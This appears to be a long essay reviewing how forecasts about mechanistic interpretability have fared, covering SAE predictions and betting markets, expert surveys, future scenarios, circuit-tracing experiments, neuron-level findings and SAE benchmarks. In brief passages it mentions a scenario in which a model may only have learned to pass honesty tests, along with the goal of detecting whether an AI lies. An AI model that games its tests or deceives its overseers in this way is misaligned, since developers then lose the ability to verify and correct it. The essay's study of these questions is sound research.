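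Casper's probabilities added up to 165%. He replied that expecting 1.65 successes from one paper didn't seem too crazy, but he accepted part of the criticism and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Under his scoring rule, though, a paper that met only the first prediction, however well, would have scored 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as low as the score of the paper that had disappointed him in May.

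Two years later, the evidence leans against most of these predictions. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, tested SAEs in four settings that are difficult for probes, including scarce data and mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage over baselines. These results don't settle the predictions, because both studies tested detection and most of Casper's predictions were about changing or attacking a model.

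*Position*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, supports a more favourable reading. It argues that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. If so, Casper's lists were a harsh test, because nearly every item involves using SAEs to do something to a model, and only a few, such as finding a new bug, depend mainly on discovery. A low score on these lists wouldn't show that SAEs are useless for safety, because a developer worried about unknown flaws might care more about discovery.

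### Betting markets

Prediction markets avoid some of these problems because they have deadlines. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price of a contract can be read as the traders' combined estimate of how likely an event is. If the price is 16%, people who think the event is more likely than that can buy and expect to profit.

One such market was about Casper's first list. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had argued in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024) that Casper was holding Anthropic to an unreasonable standard. In his view, Casper wanted to know whether SAEs beat the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether they worked at all and what they could do. He expected most of the missing achievements within a year.

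He then opened a market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, with a deadline of 26 May 2025. The work had to be public and to involve a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Since three of the ten had already happened, the market would resolve YES only if researchers achieved at least five of the other seven. At one point before the deadline, Manifold showed a 16% chance. Mowshowitz resolved the market NO on 2 June.

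This result counts against his prediction, but less decisively than it seems to. "Most" of seven achievements means at least four, but the market required five, so he could have been right even though the market resolved NO. Mowshowitz also resolved it with little investigation, writing that he presumed the achievements had not occurred and briefly inviting anyone who disagreed to make the case. He didn't publish a verdict on each item, so the result doesn't show whether the year brought four further achievements or none.

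The price deserves little weight because only 18 people ever traded. The most successful made a profit of 237 units of play money, on a site that offers newcomers 1,000 units. Few people would research the technical literature for that. Even 16% may have been too high for five difficult results, but traders had little reason to correct it.

Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, posted another market in 2024 on whether anyone would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year by using SAEs or another form of dictionary learning. A downstream task here means a practical job rather than a test of the SAE itself. The probability was 63% when Casper published his second list. He called this surprisingly low and said he would bet on YES.

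The negative results of 2025 make his confidence look excessive, but the question needed only one success to resolve YES. As Casper described the terms, SAEs could fail at detecting harmful intent and still win on a different task. Under Peng and colleagues' distinction, a good result in discovering unknown concepts might satisfy the question without showing whether SAEs can repair a model. A NO would have been much more informative than a YES, which would have shown only that dictionary learning was useful for something, because it would have meant that a year of work by several teams had produced no clear win.

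Nanda was also well placed to influence the outcome. He co-authored Smith and colleagues' negative result, and Casper had guessed that Nanda's team was already working on the problem. This isn't improper, since the people who know most about a small field usually work in it, and Nanda published a result that counted against his own team's line of research. But an outsider trading in such a market is partly betting on what a few teams will decide to work on.

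Other markets on the subject have been even smaller or vaguer. A researcher who worked on SAEs set up Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* with a detailed method for deciding the answer, and promised not to trade after an initial bet. The market attracted only two traders and 20 units of play money, and its price of 50% was uninformative.

Manifold's *Is superposition true?* has the opposite problem. The question is important, but its creator planned to settle it by a poll. One listed sign of a YES was that researchers often used the idea successfully to understand language models, and one sign of a NO was that they had abandoned this research for other approaches. Bettors are therefore partly predicting what will be popular among researchers, who can abandon a true theory because it isn't useful or get useful results from a false one.

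### What AI researchers expect by 2028

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 912 of these researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

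The median answer was "unlikely", defined in the survey as a 10 to 40% chance. Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not. Another question was whether at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was about even, or 40 to 60%. This question has a longer horizon and is also easier to satisfy, because it requires accurate explanations from only some leading systems, not typical ones.

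The 2028 question is about explanations that ordinary users receive from the AI itself. Researchers could learn to diagnose models extremely well with expert tools while users still had no access to the true reasons. Developers might also train models to explain themselves accurately without anyone understanding the networks in detail. So the survey is at best indirect evidence about what researchers expected from interpretability.

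It will also be hard to tell who was right, because a model can give a fluent, plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it made its choice. Checking the explanation requires independent evidence about what happened inside the model, and getting that evidence is one of the main aims of interpretability. If the field makes little progress by 2028, it may be impossible to say how often the explanations are true. The survey also gives no threshold for how often they must be true.

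Grace and colleagues acknowledge that only 15% of the people they contacted took part, that the respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting, and that small changes in wording can change their answers a great deal. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years when asked one way, and within 34 years when asked another. The 2028 result is good evidence that most of these researchers were pessimistic in 2023, but the exact probabilities are much less reliable.

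### Two scenarios

Scenarios give more detail than survey answers because they describe how one development might lead to another. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional leading AI company. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario's late 2025, the company's safety researchers can't tell whether their new model is committed to honesty or has only learned to pass tests. A conclusive answer would require reading the model's mind, and "interpretability techniques are not yet advanced enough for this".

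Few people in the field would have disputed that part of the forecast for 2025. The forecasters graded their scenario's predictions early in 2026 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had described. They also commented on many of the qualitative predictions, but not on the one about interpretability. A reader remarked that claims about benchmarks and revenue were being checked rigorously, while claims about whether a model was aligned remained almost impossible to test.

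The same group's later scenario, AI 2040, is much more specific. In its version of 2035, AI systems do much of the research, and mechanistic interpretability begins to work significantly better than common-sense observation of a model's behaviour. Researchers can often tell whether an AI is lying, and can sometimes trace the reasoning behind a decision. 2035 is at the late end of Amodei's five-to-ten-year bet, although the scenario describes a less complete diagnosis than the reliable one Amodei predicted.

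One critic argued in 2026 that 2035 is far too late. In the scenario, only half of US citizens have jobs by 2033, and AI labour funds a large income for the typical person. The critic found it implausible that AI could replace so many workers well before it greatly accelerated interpretability, and expected the acceleration to come first.

The critic also argued that the field was very young. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of circuits in 2020, and for several years only a handful of people worked on it. 2035 was still nine years away, which was longer than the field had existed. The critic expected the next three years to bring 1.5 to 6 times as much progress as the field's entire history, or 4 to 80 times as much with help from AI.

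The first argument is stronger. Interpretability research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI systems should speed it up sooner than many jobs that involve physical work. This argument would fail if the main difficulty were deciding whether an explanation is correct, because producing explanations faster wouldn't help much with that. The second argument shows that the field could speed up a lot, but "80 times as much progress" has no clear meaning without a unit of progress. Someone who replied to the critic agreed that the scenario was probably somewhat too pessimistic, and thought that work on model internals was already a bit useful in mid-2026 and, in the scenario's world, would be modestly useful by 2029 and very useful by 2035. These predictions differ less about the date than they seem to, since nobody has said how much better than "modestly useful" a "very useful" method must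 be.

The date in AI 2040 is also conditional. The critic took the scenario to involve an intervention that delays an intelligence explosion otherwise expected around 2029 or 2030. Without that intervention, the forecast for 2035 can't be scored fairly, whatever the state of interpretability by then.

### Why capability forecasts are easier to score

Forecasts of what AI systems can do have recently held up quite well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of these people had some experience in AI, and as a group they expected very fast progress. The table compares their median forecasts with the best results.

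| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

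The forecasters missed badly only on Cybench. On FrontierMath, they predicted a twentyfold increase and were off by less than one percentage point.

The forecasters did worse on questions without a standard test. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in four areas. OpenAI removed one of these, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended, so that question was never resolved. It raised its ratings in the other three, to which the median forecaster had given probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30%. These median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to prove a lack of skill.

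Interpretability has more in common with the risk ratings than with FrontierMath. A mathematics benchmark has known answers, and researchers can give the same problems to each new model, so forecasters can extrapolate from the scores. Researchers have no known answers for the concepts inside a language model, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* identifies this lack of a ground truth as a reason it is hard to know whether interpretations are valid.

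Some of the numbers researchers track improve predictably. Anthropic found in 2024 that its SAEs' error measures fell steadily as it used more computing power to train them. A forecaster could probably have extrapolated that trend well, but a lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the model better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most SAE studies for relying on such proxies, and argues that it isn't clear whether understanding has improved unless people get measurably better at a useful real-world task.

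The closest thing to a common yardstick is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite. It measures SAEs in eight ways because Karvonen and colleagues also found the practical relevance of earlier measures unclear. Forecasters could use it to predict how well SAEs will score by a given date. But it covers only one tool, while the best-known forecasts are about what people will be able to do with any tool that reads a model's internals. If researchers stopped using SAEs next year, forecasts of SAEBench scores would become irrelevant, much as the persuasion question did.

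A fair test of Amodei's goal would measure how many more flaws investigators find with access to a model's internals than without it. That number would also be a better thing for forecasters to predict, and researchers could measure it every year, whichever method they used.

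## Experiments in reverse-engineering whole computations

The most ambitious early forecasts were about how fully networks could be explained. Olah thought people could in principle rewrite an entire network as readable code, and he and his colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Since 2022, researchers have tried to explain language models this well and have developed fairly strict ways to check their explanations.

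### What a complete explanation needs

Researchers check a circuit by ablating, or switching off, parts of the model. The crudest way is to set a part's output to zero. Many prefer to hold it at its average value, because later layers normally receive something close to that. If the circuit is right, the model should still do the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) divided this idea into three tests. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ a score for how well either does the task. $M \setminus K$ is the model with a set of parts $K$ switched off.

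- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit leaves out nothing that matters. Switching off any set $K$ of the circuit's parts should affect the circuit and the model equally, so $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no useless parts. For each part $v$, there is some set $K$ of the other parts for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

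If part A of a model does a task and part B takes over only when A fails, a circuit made of A alone is faithful, because it and the model both score 1. But the circuit is incomplete, because when A is switched off, the model still scores 1 using B, while the circuit scores 0. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but then switching off either part alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. If B is already off, however, switching off A lowers the score from 1 to 0. The minimality test therefore lets researchers switch off other parts first.

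Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish because a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million possible sets $K$. Researchers therefore test a sample or search for the worst case. All three scores also depend on the inputs, so a circuit can pass on one kind of sentence and fail on another.

### The first circuits in language models

Wang and colleagues applied their tests to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model correctly predicts "Mary". They traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to reduce attention to John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

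They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and the circuit alone reproduced 87% of that preference. It did less well on completeness. The model has backup heads much like part B, and a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model quite differently, so the circuit was missing something. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) later found that such scores change considerably with the details of how researchers switch parts off, so the 87% isn't a fixed property of the circuit. The circuit was a partial explanation of one behaviour, the second of the four promises set out earlier.

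A much smaller network produced a much fuller explanation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 113. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles using identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

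The model's score for each candidate answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which all reach their maximum when $c$ is correct. Five values of $w$ accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. This comes close to explaining a whole model, but the model does only one task, and the explanation may not apply to similar networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task, which is some evidence against the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different models.

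Later in 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the approach on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (numbers set by training) and is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* describes how the model gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A few dozen components had most of the direct effect on the letter. Some heads picked out the correct letter, apparently by its position in the list, but when the researchers replaced the usual A to D with random labels, this account only partly explained the heads. The researchers also left open how Chinchilla works out which answer is correct, arguably the more interesting half of the task. The tools did work at that scale, which had been uncertain.

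### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's attribution graphs, which made it much quicker to propose a circuit. The easiest example to follow is the question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain its neurons. The replacement resembles an SAE, but its features predict what the MLPs in the same layer and all later layers will output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it has 30 million features.
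2. They run the prompt and record the active features, including some for Dallas, Texas and capitals. Wherever the replacement gets an MLP's output wrong, they add an error term that makes up the difference. They also fix the attention heads' choices of which tokens to draw on at whatever the real model chose.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum, $h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{st} + e_t + b_t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, $w_{st}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, $e_t$ is the contribution of the error terms and $b_t$ is a constant.
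4. They discard the features and connections that contribute little to the final answer, then group and label the rest. In this case, that leaves mainly the route described earlier, in which Texas and "capital" features together promote "Austin".
5. They test the graph on the real model, as they did when they replaced Texas with California and got Sacramento.

The larger the error terms, the less a graph explains. In a hypothetical graph, the Austin features might receive 4 units of input from Texas features, 3 from capital features, 1 directly from Dallas and 2 from error terms. The graph would then explain 80% of the input, and nobody would know what the remaining 20% represents. A path that ends at an error term can't be traced further back.

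The error terms force the calculation to produce the model's real output, so matching that output is no evidence that the graph is faithful. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. The interventions in the last step therefore matter a great deal, and it is sensible to quote Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts.

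Another gap is that the graph treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information came from the word "Dallas" but not why the model attended to that word. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the connections between features are noisy when averaged over many inputs, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. Attribution graphs therefore give incomplete explanations of single behaviours on some prompts, but they do so in a commercial model, which is an advance on the work on how Chinchilla picks multiple-choice letters.

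### Training models to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and their colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the problem easier by training models with very few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

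For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. They were also close to sufficient and necessary, because performance on the tasks stayed good when the researchers switched off everything else and fell sharply when they switched off the circuit.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This describes the entire mechanism, with no error term, and is arguably one of the most complete explanations of language-model behaviour.

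Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. This suggests that the model can be fooled by a stray open bracket in an earlier comment, which should raise the average, or by a very long list, which should dilute it. Both worked, and diluting the signal also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. This is a good example of what *Zoom In* called for, an explanation that predicts something people hadn't already observed.

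These circuits cover only three of 20 tasks, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple. The bracket circuit is much messier than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits other components with 1,217 more. The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, is only partial.

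The larger problem is that sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of similar ability, according to Gao and colleagues. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, and look for the same circuits in larger ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and to explain only a narrow set of behaviours such as deception. In a first test, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of using a single quotation mark.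 The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Two such tests can't show that the ordinary model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. Its experiments suggest that a substantial share of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. So this line of work fulfils the second promise better than any other, but only for simple behaviours in models that nobody would choose to deploy.

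### Splitting up the weights

It may also be possible to train a model in the usual way and separate its weights afterwards. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire and other institutions, do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They apply a method they call VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

VPD rewrites each table of weights $W$ as a sum of very simple tables, or subcomponents:

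$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

For an activation $x$, subcomponent $c$ computes how far $x$ points along $v_c$ and adds that much of $u_c$ to the output. Training optimizes the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given input.

The researchers' standard of faithfulness resembles the completeness test. Suppose two parts push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out. Switching both off changes nothing, so a simple ablation would suggest that neither matters, but switching off only one would change the answer. VPD counts both as important, because it requires that switching off the unimportant subcomponents in any combination, fully or partly, does little harm.

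The decomposition ended up with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. That is an impressively short list. How well it reproduces the model depends on what else is left on:

| What is running | Prediction error | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
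| Only subcomponents with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted equally badly. This comparison looks harsh because models improve most early in training. With only the important subcomponents on, the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average, than the original does. On the last column's measure, an SAE with 16 million features reached 10% after replacing a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced all the weight tables between input and output.

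The results were much worse when Bushnaq and colleagues had an algorithm search for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps of searching, the gap between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 on a standard measure where 0 means identical. After 160 steps it was 25, and after 320 it was 40. They argue, reasonably, that a good decomposition doesn't have to survive every possible attack, but they also describe theirs as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches. This result would be a serious problem for a safety argument that depended on the unimportant subcomponents being harmless.

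VPD does pass a version of the oldest test in the field. The researchers used what they had learned about the subcomponents to edit the model's weights by hand, and this changed how it predicts emotions in the way they expected. They also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. This makes VPD the most serious attempt so far to explain a whole language model, though it has produced a list of parts for the whole model and explanations of only a few behaviours.

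### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

All of this work assumes that neurons, the obvious units, are too muddled to study directly. Cammarata disputed that in October 2026. His optimism went against the trend, since both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then moved away from full reverse-engineering as a main goal.

Earlier evidence looked bleak. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons, in a project Cammarata had started, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's work on a one-layer model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

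Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different meanings. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

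His explanation is that neurons develop in a sensible way during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated. He makes a similar argument about the field's most famous muddled neuron, which responded to both cats and cars. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

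The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the rise is much less dramatic than it sounds. The 2023 figure depends on how accurately GPT-4 described neurons in a much older model. The new figure comes from preliminary audits of whether a neuron's triggers belong together, and it depends on how many weak activations the auditors count and how broadly they define a single job. Cammarata acknowledges all this, calling the essay a working hypothesis and treating the percentage as a rough indication.

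On 10 November, his colleagues published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many "experts", or groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and even a vague description can distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. They concede that some neurons have several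 unrelated functions.

Other groups have found evidence that supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for using SAEs to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what triggers it. One neuron in a Llama model responded to questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. These triggers seemed unrelated, but the neuron was promoting the word "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, they found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

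None of this rules out superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a compromise in which concepts overlap in the activations passed between layers, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that VPD, which she helped to develop, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons. This evidence is weakened by the fact that VPD reproduced the model imperfectly and may have missed some subcomponents.

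### What the critics dispute

The critics mostly doubted the essay's conclusion more than its observations. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, in *Media Monitor*'s summary, and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and thought Cammarata stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

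Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Cammarata is counting neurons whose function someone can name, while Hilton is estimating how much of the model's workings people understand. Hilton gives no unit for that understanding, but naming the parts would clearly be only a first step toward it.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep the rise in error within Tigges and colleagues' limit of 2.9%. In every ordinary model family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

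| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, a full account of a single predicted token would take 286,000 lines, not counting any explanation of how the neurons interact. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure looks better because it leaves out the "shared expert" that processes every token. When the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

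These results don't show whether each neuron has one job, which the group plans to study separately, so they don't contradict the 90% figure. But they suggest that Cammarata's discovery, if it holds up, fulfils the first promise very well but leaves most of the second and third unfulfilled. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, which also supports this view.

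### Is an explanation getting cheaper?

Nobody has published consistent figures over time for how much effort this work takes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand an attribution graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The OpenAI researchers spent roughly one researcher-day on each of their three sparse circuits. Both figures exclude training the replacement model or the sparse model, and both come from analyses that succeeded.

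Spending a day on each behaviour is manageable for ten behaviours, but a thousand would take one person more than four working years, and a commercial model surely has many more than that. Attribution graphs are also limited because a few hours of work explains how the model handles only one prompt, and the explanation may not hold for the next one.

The cost of labelling parts has almost certainly fallen much faster. Goodfire's agents can describe neurons with little human help, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't do this for every neuron in a large model. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of good units to reason about is holding back automated research, so cleaner neurons or subcomponents might make whole circuits cheaper to explain as well. But the amount to explain is also growing. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the cost of describing a neuron would have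 to fall twentyfold to keep the cost of describing one token's active neurons the same.

The human time needed to explain a simple behaviour has therefore probably fallen since 2022. Nobody knows how much effort a complicated one would take, because nobody has yet explained one completely. Qwen3-32B, a modest model by the standards of late 2026, is nearly 500 times the size of VPD's target model. The experiments so far give little idea of how much work it would take to write Olah's readable code for a model of that size, if it is possible at all.

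## Benchmark tests of dictionary learning against simpler methods

Dictionary learning can be worthwhile even if nobody ever explains a whole network. Its supporters claimed that researchers could scale SAEs from toy networks to the most advanced models, and that the features they found there would be useful. The first claim has held up much better than the second.

### From one layer to frontier models

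Bricken and colleagues published their dictionary for a one-layer research model in October 2023. Within eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each applied dictionary learning to a large commercial model.

| Model | Date | Dictionary | Quality of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer research model | October 2023 | 4,096 features for 512 neurons | Kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text |
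| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 34 million features, about 12 million of them in use | Captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | 16 million features | GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power |

The measures in the last column aren't comparable. But the largest Sonnet dictionary was about 8,000 times as large as the one-layer model's, which supports Olah's view that much of the remaining problem was engineering.

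The Sonnet dictionary appears to cover only some of the model's concepts. About 65% of its features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, so Amodei's figure of over 30 million features overstates the number of working ones, which is about 12 million. If Sonnet contained a billion concepts, which he thought possible even for a small model, those 12 million would cover about 1% of them. His estimate is rough, but there is also direct evidence that features are missing. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

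Larger dictionaries would presumably fill some of these gaps, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would fill them all. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs found. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers with about 20 features active. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, four popular kinds of SAE all captured about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth found 43%. Real concepts may be easier to separate than these random directions were. Still, the SAEs were worst at finding rare features, and a tendency that rarely shows itself is the sort of thing a safety researcher would most want to find.

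### Tests against randomness

With real language models, researchers don't have a known set of correct features to check against, so they usually judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how well an AI model can describe what activates each feature. It is easy to do well on these scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network produces different activations for "dog" and "cat", so an SAE can find a distinct feature for each word.

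Korznikov and colleagues instead used a real model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the features kept their random starting directions. In another, they could move only a limited angle away from those directions. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature activates stayed random.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
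| Share of variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well an AI model could describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with movable arrows, which did particularly well, is less random than its name suggests. Each arrow had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random arrows in a layer of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the arrows stayed close to where they began. But a turn of 37 degrees gives an arrow of length 1 a sideways component of 0.6, and training can point that component in any direction, which left these SAEs plenty of room to learn real features.

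Both studies are better evidence against the scores than against SAEs, since a meaningful feature and a meaningless one might get the same score. A better test is to compare SAEs with a strong rival method on a practical task, as Casper had asked.

### Probing in difficult conditions

The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and three colleagues. They chose probing as the test because people already use it to detect things that matter for safety and a list of meaningful features should help with it.

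The researchers collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions. For example, a probe had to tell whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a place is in Manhattan. They used Gemma 2 9B for most of the work and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

To make an SAE probe, the researchers ran the model's activation at the last token of a text through the SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted logistic regression, the standard simple probe, to those features. They compared these probes with five methods that used the original activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, a method based on decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network.

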